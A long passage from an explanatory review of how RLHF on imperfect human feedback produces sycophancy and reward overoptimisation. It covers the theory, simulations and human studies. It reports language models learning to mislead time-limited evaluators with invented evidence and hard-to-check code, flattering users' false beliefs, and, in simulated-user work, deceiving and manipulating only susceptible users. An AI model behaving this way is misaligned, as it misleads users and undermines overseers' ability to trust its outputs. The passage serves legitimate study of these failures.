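Some changes affect how decisive a rater is without affecting which answer they prefer. If a rater gives every difference in quality twice as much weight, their chance of choosing an answer with a one-point lead rises from 73% to 88%. The reward model will learn larger gaps between answers but rank them in the same order.

A change in which features the rater values doesn't cancel, which is why the rater in the earlier example, who came to weigh style as heavily as accuracy, switched to the other answer. If quality is a weighted sum of the two features, the difference between the answers is

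$$R(A) - R(B) = w_{\text{acc}}\,\Delta_{\text{acc}} + w_{\text{style}}\,\Delta_{\text{style}}$$

where each Δ is A's lead on that feature and each w is the weight the rater gives it. Subtracting one opinion from the other removes anything the two answers share, but the weights multiply the features on which they differ.

Raters' choices can also change when the weight they give to each quality hasn't. Early in training, a chatbot's answers may differ a lot in accuracy, so raters decide most comparisons on accuracy. Once nearly all its answers are accurate, or raters can no longer spot the errors, they see almost no difference in accuracy and choose on style instead. A developer who notices that raters increasingly choose the better-written answer might think they have started to care less about accuracy. Showing them some of the early pairs again would help to check this.

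The virtual-dog experiments can't show whether people come to value different features as a learner improves, because the researchers told every participant what the dog was supposed to do. People who rate chatbots often have to decide for themselves what makes an answer good.

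## Theory and simulation: what optimising imperfect feedback does

People who decide for themselves what makes a chatbot's answer good may reward qualities that its developers don't want, such as agreement. A user who believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise may prefer an answer that says so. A model trained on such choices may become sycophantic, meaning it endorses what users believe or want to hear even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic. Theory and simulation can show how a slight preference among raters becomes a large change in a model, and what happens when developers repeat the training.

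### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what RLHF does if training finds the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting policy. The probability of each answer y to a prompt x then becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where r is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the optimisation pressure. It equals 1 divided by the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which researchers often also call β, so a larger β here lets training move the policy further.

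Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to some prompt agree with the user's false belief and 70% correct it. The reward model gives 1 point to every agreeing answer and 0.5 to every correction. At β = 2, training multiplies the probability of agreeing answers by e² (about 7.39) and that of corrections by e (about 2.72), then rescales both. The new share of agreeing answers is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54$$

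At β = 4 it is about 76%. Only the optimisation pressure differs between the two cases, since the raters and the reward model are the same. The raters' preference is also fairly weak. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a half-point lead means they pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time.

The general result covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as being long or sounding confident. If g is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, the trait's share changes by

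$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)$$

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait have a larger average weight, exp(βr), than answers without it. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with that weight among the starting model's answers.

The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the trait. If 1% of its answers had agreed with the false belief, the same rewards at β = 4 would have raised agreement to only 7%. A model that already states a fact correctly almost every time, whatever the user says, gives few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

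Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the example, an agreeing answer wins whenever at least one of the N agrees, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% for four answers and 99.7% for sixteen. Only the order of the scores matters, so these probabilities would be the same if agreeing answers scored only a hundredth of a point higher.

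### From biased raters to a biased reward

Optimisation amplifies an existing gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers rather than creating one. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons between one answer of each kind, because comparing two answers of the same kind can't show which kind raters prefer. For each mixed pair, they calculate the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, and then average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the gap between the average rewards of the two kinds of answer.

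Averaging log-odds differs from counting wins. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are blatantly wrong and win only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons. But the blatantly wrong answers lose so heavily that the average log-odds are −0.09, so very gentle training would slightly reduce agreement.

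Stronger training would reverse this. At β = 1, agreement in this example rises from 30% to about 37%. Training has almost eliminated the blatantly wrong answers and made the plausible ones more common. A developer who looked only at average rewards would have predicted that agreement would fall. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, where agreement rises under weak pressure but falls under strong pressure because a few corrections have very high rewards.

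Experiments have found that raters sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, perhaps because an agreeing answer feels kinder, even to a rater who knows it is wrong. Raters may also share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, models should become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts than when they rate answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

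### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. On prompts that express a false belief, developers subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its corrections. In the first example, m₁ is exp(β) and m₀ is exp(β/2), so the penalty is 0.5 at any level of pressure. Both kinds of answer then score 0.5, so agreement stays at 30%.

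The penalty stops training from making the model more sycophantic but doesn't remove the sycophancy it started with. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the model learned from its raters.

Using the penalty requires a detector for answers that endorse a user's false belief. Such answers are hard to detect when the user only implies the belief, or when the answer supports it by omitting the evidence against it. The detector is another proxy, and strong training could produce answers that flatter the user without triggering it. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single one for all prompts with false beliefs. That would hold average agreement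 steady, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not test their penalty, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made answers less sycophantic.

### Checking the theory against real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer, such as "Are you sure?" They generated 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user's view in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the answers.

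The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on the rest, so training with these reward models should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. Larger reward models were no better, as the proportion was similar at about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Some of the gap may come from style. The instruction to support the user probably also made answers warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no false belief to correct.

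They then sorted the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement, and ran best-of-N sampling with a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where it did and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The result does show that a reward gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model also became more sycophantic after PPO training, but this compares only one pair of models.

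The theory assumes that the reward model has learned from unlimited data and that training reaches the ideal policy. Real reward models also make mistakes unrelated to what raters prefer, and a policy can exploit those too.

### When a rising reward means falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this problem. Collecting thousands of human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

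To measure how far training had moved a policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average increase in log probability across the trained policy's answers. It is zero for an unchanged policy. If every answer the policy now gives is ten times as probable as before, the divergence is about 2.3. Gao and colleagues used its square root, about 1.5 in this case, as their measure of distance, d.

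With reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell. This formula fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting model has a true reward of 0. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. This β is unrelated to the optimisation pressure in Shapira and colleagues' theory.

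With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7. It falls back to zero at d = 7.4 and to about −1.5 at d = 10, where the model is worse than before training. A developer watching only the proxy reward would have had no reason to stop.

Gao and colleagues argue that random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a proxy equals true quality plus well-behaved noise, choosing high scorers selects partly for noise, which slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. The fall probably comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout those data, the policy may learn to write answers so long that the pattern no longer holds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a similar explanation. Its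 method repeatedly refits the reward model with more weight on the old comparisons that best represent the current policy. This outperformed standard RLHF in summarisation and chatbot experiments without new labels.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not begin to overoptimise sooner. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy had only the same effect as stopping training early, since it did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

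Their gold model also labelled every pair without error, whereas human raters often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels. They trained five reward models and gave the policy the lowest of the five scores, so that it could exploit an error only if all five shared it. This prevented overoptimisation when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times as large, and the policy ended up noticeably worse.

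Flipped labels are a mild imperfection because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. If raters consistently prefer answers that agree with them, all five reward models will learn to score those answers higher, and taking the lowest score won't help.

### Repeating the feedback

If overoptimisation comes from a reward model that no longer matches the policy, collecting new judgements should reduce it. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds, with a new reward model in each. They assumed that each round covers a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. One round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them give

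$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

In the example with α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, four rounds add 0.5 × 10 × log 4, or about 6.9. True reward is about +5.4 instead of −1.5, although the policy has moved just as far. Doubling the number of rounds adds the same amount each time, about 3.5, so each further round adds less than the one before. The formula can't hold for very many rounds, because it predicts that true reward grows without limit. Gao and colleagues did not run the repeated rounds.

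Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of feedback and training, with a fixed gold model of 7 billion parameters standing in for the human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

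After one round, policies that had moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 (d ≈ 14) collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that began each round from the original model kept positive scores even at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but for most versions the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

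Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, still worked much better than doing a single round. Combining the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the newest one, except when the reward models were larger.

The choice of starting point mattered more. Wolf and colleagues compared three:

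| Where each round starts | What happened over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original model, before any RLHF | Most reliable, with the least overoptimisation |
| A point between the previous round's start and its result | Improved steadily on average, but did not rescue the worst runs |
| The latest policy | Overoptimised again in round two and did not recover; average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

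With the same data rule as in the last row, the policy improved in every round when training restarted from the original model each time. A new reward model can correct the old one's errors, but it can't easily undo what the policy has already learned from them. Continued training had also made the latest policy's answers less varied, which left it less to learn from.

These results support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that repetition helps, but they don't fit the formula closely. The formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, which was the worst choice in the simulation. The formula and the simulation can be reconciled, because the formula assumes that each round covers only a fraction of the distance, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length. In the invented example, four rounds of distance 10 would lose 1.5 points each and end at about −6. On this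 reading, developers who continue from the latest policy need to keep each round short. Returning to the original model is safer, but it discards the progress of earlier rounds and limits how far the policy can go.

In both studies, the gold model scores answers by the same standard throughout. The simulations therefore test whether fresh feedback can keep a reward model accurate, but not what happens when the evaluator's own judgement changes. They also define the gold model's score as true quality, so they leave out cases where human raters choose the worse answer, an error that further rounds of feedback can't fix.

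### When new judgements don't help

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can fail even when the evaluator is always right. Developers train the next reward model on the policy's answers, so those answers affect how the policy is scored later. Standard training does not account for this influence and pushes the policy towards whatever the current reward model scores highly. The policy may then produce more answers that the reward model scores wrongly, and new data from those answers may reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

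They demonstrated this with a task in which a policy chooses ten numbers and true quality peaks at one combination. At each of 4,000 steps, they retrained a small reward model on the 50 most recent choices. The policy approached the best combination and then drifted away. When they added a correction for the policy's influence on the reward model, the policy reached the best combination and stayed there.

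The failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and larger reward models often made standard training work much better. This may explain why Wolf and colleagues found improvement where Gauthier and colleagues found collapse. Wolf and colleagues' best version kept all its old comparisons and returned to the original policy. In the ten-number task, the policy never returned to its original state, and the reward model saw only recent data.

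Gauthier and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another model's preferences in place of human ones. On 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, an AI judge preferred the corrected version to the standard one in 63% of the contests that weren't ties. That version used the true preferences to calculate its correction, which real developers can't do. A version that estimated the correction won 242 contests, lost 201 and tied 374. The contests only compare the methods with each other, so they don't show whether standard training made the language model worse.

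### When preferences change as well

Most work on RLHF assumes that people's preferences stay the same, an assumption that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) provides some evidence against this assumption. It trained separate models on individual people's answers from a series of sessions. The models made more errors for people whose answers were unstable. In three of four settings, a model trained on one session also became less accurate at predicting answers from later sessions. Random inconsistency would explain the first result but not the second, since noise alone shouldn't make predictions less accurate for later sessions.

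*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar result for a deployed chatbot. Its reward models predicted people's choices in later batches of comparisons only 50% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch improved after the developers trained on it. People's preferences may have changed, but the chatbot had also changed, and choices between two good answers are harder to predict than choices between a good one and a bad one.

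In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users whose preferences move towards whatever a system shows them. In each round the system produces candidates, users select the ones they like, and developers train the next version on the selection. The users' preferences then shift part of the way towards the new version's average output.

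A small example shows the effect of shifting preferences. Suppose a chatbot writes 60% of its answers in a formal style and 40% in a casual one, and users have no preference. If they stay indifferent, the formal share stays at 60%. Now let their preference move halfway towards the chatbot's current mix after each round, and let a one-point difference in reward multiply the odds of selection by e². The formal share rises to 65% by the second round, 84% by the fourth and 98% by the sixth. The users, who were indifferent at the start, end up strongly preferring the formal style.

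Wei and colleagues prove that, without outside data, any type of output can take over in this way if the system and its users favour it enough at the start. They tested the idea on an image generator, with a formula in place of real users. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. When 90% of each round's training data came from a fixed set of real photographs, the mix stayed close to even in both cases.

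We can learn less about changing preferences from the experiment than from the theory. The simulated users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output in each round, and the users strongly preferred one type of image from the start. Selection would have favoured that type even if their preferences had never changed. Varying how fast their preferences shifted made little difference to the outcome.

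The proof that outside data prevents a takeover also doesn't cover the experiment. With the selection strength that Wei and colleagues used, their condition would hold only if users' selections made up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, compared with 10% in the experiment. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case condition and that much less outside data may be enough in practice. The stable mix is therefore an experimental result for one image generator, though they report supporting tests with a second image generator and a small language model.

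*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses several models that train on each other's outputs while different groups of users select the outputs they like. In that setting, stronger selection by a model's own users doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to what those users want.

The users in Wei and colleagues' work come to like what they see, whereas people who trained the virtual dog became harder to please after it had behaved well. Having raters compare two answers cancels out a uniform rise in their standards, but not a change in which qualities they value. Researchers could study such a change by repeating Wolf and colleagues' simulation with a gold model that gradually gives more weight to style and less to accuracy, then scoring the final policies by the original standard.

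## Experiments with language models trained on human judgement

The simulations had no human raters, so they can't show whether people would notice a model getting worse. Wen and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training, giving them a few minutes per answer. They measured the answers' true quality separately from the human ratings.

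### Checking answers against the clock

In one task, the model had to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. Other people with no time limit had already settled the correct answers.

In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the trained model or the original.

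For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. For the programming task, they automatically rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

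| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming, automatic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

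Evaluators approved more answers after training, but correctness barely improved. The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. In the first column, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

The evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The errors had become harder to see. After training, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The problem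 was therefore not evaluator drift but errors that evaluators couldn't detect, as with the coach who can't spot a misspelt drug name.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on this study and reported their results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their copies of the trained reading model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before RLHF, the model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

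One possible reason, based on the code, is that the policy saw fewer than the first 500 tokens of each story during training. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads, and the stories averaged about 5,000 of them. Chandna and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough to answer the question, and it rated about 86% to 88% as insufficient.

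The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check it against the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that are hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, so the cut-off ones probably explain less of the programming result than the missing stories do of the reading result.

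Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with a reward model trained on general human preferences. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer policy that could read longer texts. They also told the policy to reason before choosing an answer and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

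To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the stories were necessary for most of the gain. But even without the stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the decline in the original experiment must also have depended on the older model or its instructions.

This is a single rerun of one experiment, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. The starting accuracy of 49% is no better than guessing between two options. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer in the required format.

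Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the retrained model's remaining errors were more convincing. If people had approved its wrong answers as often as in the original study, 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

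Their test is also narrower than the original claim, because they looked only for accuracy falling while the reward rose. Wen and colleagues' central finding was that approval rose while accuracy hardly changed, so the test would miss a model that became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with only a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that a reward model without the story imitates that weakness. They also pointed out that many developers cut long texts because they can't afford the computing power to train on them. Wen and colleagues had neither instructed the models to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded deception.

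The last point is fair, because training a model with a judge that can be fooled is different from instructing it to fool the judge. But the human evaluators in the study had three minutes with the story, while the reward model had no access to it and was therefore much worse informed than the people it stood in for. The paper also presented the problem as one that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the main text does not present this omission as part of the design.

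The human measurements are still valid. People with time to read only part of a story approved many more wrong answers after the model's training, and so did programmers who could run the code. This is good evidence that optimising for a judge who can't check the answer can produce errors that people miss. It is weak evidence of how often this happens when the judge has the relevant information. The programming result supports the original claim better, although its reward came from tests rather than people.

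### When training on judgements raises accuracy

The rerun also shows that human feedback can make a model more accurate. Its reward model was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, which weren't designed to teach reading comprehension. Those preferences still raised accuracy by 23 points once both the policy and the reward model had access to the story.

In an experiment in their paper's appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward models with a more careful source of judgement. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the answer that people with unlimited time had settled on, and the programming model only for passing all of a problem's tests. Correctness rose in both tasks, but when evaluators judged the results on 160 problems, approval rose only slightly or fell.

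On the reading task, this happened because the reward depended only on the answer, not the explanation. The explanations stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". A developer relying on hurried ratings could have concluded that this training had failed and preferred the version that had learned to persuade.

The result also casts doubt on part of the reanalysis. If this training used the same shortened stories, the policy must have been able to learn something useful from the opening of a story or the wording of the options. The missing text would then have made correct answers hard but not impossible to learn, and more of the problem would have come from the blind judge.

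### Whether raters prefer agreement

A judge may have all the relevant information and still prefer an answer for the wrong reason. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the first large study of this, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They examined 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

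Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can enlarge an advantage of that size. In the earlier example with β = 4, it would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to about 53%.

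Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between two replies to a user with a false belief, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had instructed a model to agree and then picked the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment mainly measures how well crowdworkers without internet access could spot a good argument for something false. It doesn't test whether they liked being agreed with, because they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves.

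Optimising against the preference model behind Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of several answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the same kind of error became more common during reinforcement learning. Human preferences can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because the preference model had learned partly from AI judgements and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

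*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right, which earlier work had often failed to do. For three collections of human preferences, an AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

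| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, choosing as if the request were theirs | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. Much of the preference came from claims that deserved agreement. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured answers that supported a user's invalid moral claims, such as a mistaken view of who was to blame in a quarrel. The preference there also grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

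Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people would reward agreement more when they rated answers to their own prompts, and the contrast between website users and crowdworkers fits that. But the two groups saw different prompts and answers from different models, so this isn't a clean test. Some of the categories may also be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and if the two compared here had only about 100 each, the 20-point difference would be roughly two standard errors. The AI grader was fairly reliable, agreeing with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

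Even appropriate agreement could cause problems in training. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

### How people rate flattering replies

Preference datasets record which answer a person preferred but not how it affected them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

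People who received the endorsement rated the replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Across the three experiments, endorsement raised rated quality by between 9% and 15%. But in the live conversations, it made people about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

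One of the experiments also varied the style of the replies, making some warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. This did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, so they were misled by replies that took their side rather than by a friendly tone.

The experiments did not include a neutral reply because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. Their results therefore can't show whether people enjoy flattery or only dislike criticism. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) helps to separate the two. In this study, people evaluated replies about conflicts at home and at work, at five levels from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell when the replies became flattering. In most conditions, people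 did not find the most flattering replies warmer either.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit when people used a chatbot. They used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was gently supportive and one agreed with almost everything. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

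| Version | Accuracy after a user argued for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeing | 8.7% |

People rated the accuracy-first version as the least respectful and least satisfying. Its average respect rating was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the version that agreed most. Making the model more agreeable greatly reduced its accuracy, but neither of the flattering versions scored significantly higher than the model with no special instructions, which already agreed with users often.

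The accuracy figures come from a separate automated test, so nobody in the study chose a wrong answer over a right one. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as how often it disagreed, and people may have disliked its manner. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to get comments on emails they had written. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good whichever version had helped, although Naveed and Fain note that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

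These experiments suggest that ratings would push a model away from criticism more strongly than towards flattery. A reward model that learned people's ratings accurately would stop raising its scores once the praise in a reply became excessive. But if its training data contained few such replies, overoptimisation could make the policy more supportive than people like.

People can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than restrained ones, a very large difference. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the chatbots that took their side as "objective" or "fair". People may find it harder to recognise agreement as flattery when it concerns their own behaviour, especially if nobody has suggested that it might be flattery.

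### Training directly on users' approval

Most of these studies measured what people liked but did not use their ratings to train a model. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did train language models on user approval, though the users were simulated. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

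An example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest answers 70% of the time and of manipulative ones 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest answers 50% of the time and of manipulative ones 90% of the time. An honest model's overall approval is 69.6%. A model that manipulates everyone gets 11.6%, so training would quickly discourage it. A model that manipulates only the susceptible 2% gets 70.4%.

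The average has risen by less than one point, which a developer would hardly notice. But manipulation raises approval by 40 points in conversations with susceptible users, which creates a strong training incentive to manipulate them. The model can learn to do this if something in the conversation indicates which users are susceptible.

Using paid annotators makes this kind of targeting harder. If one pool of annotators rates all the answers, a prompt usually contains no clue about who will rate the answer, so the policy can only learn what annotators like on average. In a live conversation, the answer is rated by the user, who has just described their beliefs and troubles.

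Users also have more at stake. An annotator who reads about someone else's quarrel can say that the writer behaved badly without feeling criticised. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to imagine that the requests were their own, but they still favoured false moral reassurance much less than Chatbot Arena's users did. Developers can also give annotators instructions and time, and check their work against known answers, which they can't do with a member of the public who clicks a thumbs-up.

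User ratings also have advantages, because users know what they were trying to do and may be the only people who ever learn whether the advice worked. But users who rate a reply immediately can't know this yet. Annotators can miss errors in subjects they don't know, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. Neither source is safer for every task, but users' immediate approval seems least reliable for personal advice.

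Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they object to treating the reading experiment as evidence about training on annotators' judgements. Micah Carroll co-authored both their reanalysis and the experiment with simulated users.

### Adapting to the evaluator

Feedback can harm people by moving their attention from the task to themselves. Training could similarly make a language model's answers depend more on the evaluator and less on the task, even though the model has no self-esteem to protect. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same task with different information about its reader.

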